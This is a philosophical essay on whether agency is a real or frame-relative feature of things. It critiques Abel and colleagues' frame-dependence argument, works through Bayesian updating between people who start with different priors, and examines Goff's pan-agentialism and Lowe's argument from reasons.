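Kant doubted that anyone would ever explain a blade of grass the way Newton had explained the motion of the planets. Darwin came closer than Kant expected. Natural selection explains how an eye can come to be useful for seeing although nobody intended it, so design is no longer the only model we have. A Kantian can reply that natural selection works only on things that already maintain and reproduce themselves. That is true, but biologists can now describe in chemical terms much of how a cell maintains itself. They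 still talk about what organs are for, and it would be hard to do biology without such talk. But Kant's view requires that no human being could understand an organism without it, and that now looks doubtful.

Kant's view also concerns purposes rather than action. A blade of grass can be organised for its own survival without doing anything we would call an action, so even if Kant were entirely right about purposes, it would remain open whether every organism is an agent. He treated human action separately, and held that we have to regard ourselves as free when we deliberate.

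### Agency relative to a frame

On Kant's view there may be a fact that we can't reach. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, suggest that there is no single fact to reach. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, divide one of them in two, and argue that we can't apply any of the resulting four without first making a choice that they consider arbitrary:

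1. *An agent has a boundary.* When a man feels his way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of him or as part of his surroundings. Similarly, we can count a program's random number generator as inside or outside the program.
2. *An agent is the source of what it does.* A bird flapping its wings seems to be one, and a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't. But in Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents, the result depends on which variables a researcher puts in the causal model.
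3. *An agent has goals.* Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude goals like these, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or for useful ones.
4. *An agent adapts.* Suppose a program always gives the same output for the same input. We could say that it adapts, because its output changes when the input does. We could also say that it doesn't, because it follows a fixed rule.

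Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame. A system must meet all four conditions to be an agent, so they conclude that it is an agent only relative to a frame.

A mathematical example supports the third step. Researchers sometimes try to infer a system's goal by asking which rewards would make its behaviour optimal. But if every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal, so that reward fits a cat, a program and a falling rock equally well.

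The example confirms that behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal, but it doesn't show that all the goals that fit explain the behaviour equally well. A reward of zero everywhere fits whatever a cat does, so we learn nothing about the cat from it. We can also intervene, as Adams did with his rats. Abel and colleagues say that behaviour leaves the reward underdetermined "without intervention", which allows that intervening may help.

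Abel and colleagues are also too quick to treat a choice as arbitrary just because other choices are possible. People can disagree about how little hair a man must have to be bald, but a man with no hair at all is bald on every reasonable standard. Perhaps a cat meets the four conditions on every reasonable frame and a stone on none. There would then be a real difference between things that act and things that don't, even if some cases were unclear. To rule this out, Abel and colleagues would have to show that some frame on which a stone meets all four conditions is as good as ours. They show only that the stone can be described as having a goal.

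The comparison with physics also needs more work. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track. Physicists can calculate one speed from the other, and people using either frame agree about whether the train hits the buffers. Abel and colleagues don't yet have rules for translating between their frames or a list of facts that all frames share. They acknowledge that they haven't defined a frame precisely or proved their claim formally, and that they don't know how we should choose between frames.

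If a frame is just a set of decisions about what "boundary", "source", "goal" and "adapt" mean, then frame-dependence is much less surprising than it sounds, because any claim depends on what its words mean. Once we define "adapts" as changing its output when its input changes, whether the program adapts is an ordinary fact about the program. So a good part of Abel and colleagues' argument supports Chalmers's advice to say what we mean.

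The argument also covers only agency as they define it, roughly the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They expect other definitions to be frame-dependent too, but they don't show this for Steward's. If a cat in exactly the same state could have done something else, that remains true wherever we draw the boundary round the cat.

### Moving people who start far apart

Where a real disagreement remains, people may start with very different views about which answer is likely. For example, Ada might start out 90% confident that only living things have a special power to act, while Ben starts out 10% confident.

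According to Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, each of them should respond to new evidence by multiplying their odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the restriction holds / probability of the evidence if it doesn't)

If evidence is equally likely whether or not agency is restricted to special beings, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither side should change its mind. Most of what we know about how bacteria swim is evidence of this kind. Defenders and opponents of the restriction both expect bacteria to swim towards sugar, so watching more bacteria won't help settle the disagreement.

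Now suppose somebody discovers evidence that is three times as likely if there is no restriction as if there is one. This divides each person's odds on the restriction by three. Ada's odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so she should be 75% confident in it. Ben's fall from 1:9 to 1:27, so he should be about 4% confident. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but Ada still thinks the restriction is probably true and Ben still thinks it is almost certainly false.

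They could still come to agree. A second independent discovery of the same strength would lower Ada's confidence to 50% and Ben's to about 1%. After four such discoveries, Ada would be only 10% confident, which is where Ben started. Different starting points matter less as evidence accumulates, provided that the evidence favours one side and they agree about how strongly it does.

People who disagree about whether agency is restricted to beings of a special kind may also disagree about what an experiment would show. Suppose Ada accepts such a restriction, and chemists assemble a cell from lifeless ingredients that swims towards sugar. If she thinks that God separately gives each living thing its power to act, she might have expected the cell to lie still, and she should now be less confident. But if she thinks, as O'Connor does about people, that a power emerges whenever the parts are suitably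 arranged, she would have expected the cell to swim, just as someone who rejects the restriction would, so the result should not change her confidence. Before we can say how much the experiment should move her, we need to know which restriction she believes in and what she expects to see if it is true.

When nothing we could observe favours either side, the disagreement comes down to how likely each side thought its view was before looking at any evidence. Some of these starting odds are still better than others, and we can ask what reasons people have for theirs. Someone who starts out almost certain that only beings born on a Tuesday can act has made a mistake, even if no experiment refutes them.

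### Free agency as a starting point

Some philosophers think our knowledge of our own agency is one of those reasons. In *Panpsychism and Free Will*, Goff distinguishes conservative naturalists, who look for the simplest theory that accounts for observations and experiments, from liberal naturalists, who think a theory may also have to account for what he calls basic data. His best example is consciousness. Nobody can see my headache by looking into my skull, but a theory on which I have no headache is incomplete.

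Goff suggests that free agency may be a basic datum as well. He bases this on an argument of Lowe's, which runs roughly as follows:

1. We sometimes do things because there is good reason to do them.
2. If earlier events caused all our decisions, the fact that there was a good reason would play no part in explaining what we did.
3. So at least some of our decisions are not the result of earlier events. We cause things ourselves, and nothing causes us to do so.

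A conservative naturalist might answer that perhaps we never really respond to reasons. Goff replies that this could be a double standard. Scientists assume that there is a world outside their minds and that their senses are a fairly good guide to it. If they may assume this because inquiry would otherwise be impossible, then perhaps we may assume that we can respond to reasons, because deliberation seems to require it.

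This is a good reply to someone who rejects the first step, but most reductionists accept that step and reject the second. A pocket calculator shows 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, and the circuits fully explain why. The calculator also shows 4 because 4 is the right answer, since its makers chose circuits that give right answers. Evolution and education might similarly have given us brains that respond to good reasons. Lowe could object that the calculator doesn't recognise that the answer is right. That seems true, but he would still have to show that recognising a reason can't be an event with earlier causes.

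The charge that Goff's starting point begs the question is therefore partly fair. Almost everybody can accept that people weigh reasons and act because of them. But describing this as libertarian agent causation, in which nothing causes the agent to cause what she does, puts one side's theory into the description of what both sides have to explain. Consciousness is different, because we can describe a headache without saying what headaches consist in.

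Goff can answer that he is only arguing that if we take free agent causation and consciousness as basic data, a certain theory becomes plausible. He isn't trying to prove that we have this kind of freedom. One can accept his conditional without accepting that these are basic data, and he acknowledges that he has only gestured at the case for treating them that way. He also says that consciousness is the hardest of his data to deny. So his argument doesn't beg the question, but using it to show that reductionists are wrong would.

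The theory that Goff thinks becomes plausible, which he calls *pan-agentialism*, doesn't restrict agency at all. On this theory, even particles act freely. They behave predictably because each has only one simple inclination and doesn't understand that there could be reasons to resist it. Goff compares them to a very young child who wants some cheese, can reach it, and has no thought of leaving it. The child will certainly go for the cheese, but in Goff's view nothing forces the child to.

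### Simplicity, explanation and arbitrary lines

Goff's main reason for thinking that particles choose is simplicity. If people cause things freely and everything else causes things by compulsion, there are two very different kinds of causation in the world, whereas there is only one if particles choose too. Reductionists also appeal to simplicity, but they get to one kind of causation by holding that people cause things the way particles are ordinarily thought to. The restriction claim, that there is a basic power to act and only a few things have it, does worst by this standard.

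Simplicity can mean several things, though. Pan-agentialism has one kind of causation but gives inclinations to every particle. Goff also expects the conscious part of a human brain to be a fundamental thing, and he thinks that when people respond to reasons, they behave differently from what we would predict from the physics of their particles. These additions make the theory less simple than it looked. A reductionist who can account for the same facts with events alone has the simpler view. The dispute is then about whether events do account for those facts, so Goff's data matter again.

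It also counts in favour of an assumption if it helps to explain many things that would otherwise seem unrelated. Self-maintenance connects feeding, repair, growth and a cell's response to damage, even if it isn't what makes something an agent. Flexible pursuit of a goal helps explain the behaviour of cats, programs and perhaps committees. By contrast, a basic power that only agents have seems to explain little except that they act, which is what we wanted to understand. But covering more cases isn't always an advantage. Hyman's account covers everything that causes change, so it doesn't help us understand why a spider goes round an obstacle and a falling pebble doesn't.

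Living things differ from stones in many connected ways, so a line around them isn't arbitrary in every sense. It may still be arbitrary to say that only living things can act, if nothing about being alive helps to explain the power to act. As with the brute facts discussed earlier, a general law connecting agency with some kind of organisation would be better than a bare list of agents. People who don't restrict agency to a special kind can face a similar objection, as Dung does about his threshold for goal-directedness. He can at least point to a difference in what things on either side of the threshold do, and accept that its exact position is partly a matter of convenience.

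There is no agreed way to weigh these considerations. Ada may care more about doing justice to her experience of making choices, and Ben may care more about having as few kinds of causes as possible. They can still check whether they apply their own standards consistently. If Ada rejects ghosts because they would be an unnecessary addition to physics, she should explain why a basic power to act isn't one too. If Ben trusts his experience when he feels pain, he should explain why he gives it no weight when he feels that he could have stayed in bed. He might answer that anyone who feels pain is in pain, but someone can feel able to do something without being able to do it, like Hume's paralysed man.

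They can also look at how similar assumptions have turned out before. Many people were once sure that the planets moved with a purpose and that nobody could explain life through chemistry. Neither belief was a good guide to astronomy or biology. If Ada's confidence comes mainly from how things strike her, these cases are a reason for her to start with odds lower than 9 to 1. They aren't a reason to doubt that she ever does anything, because she can give up the idea of a special power and still believe that she raised her arm.
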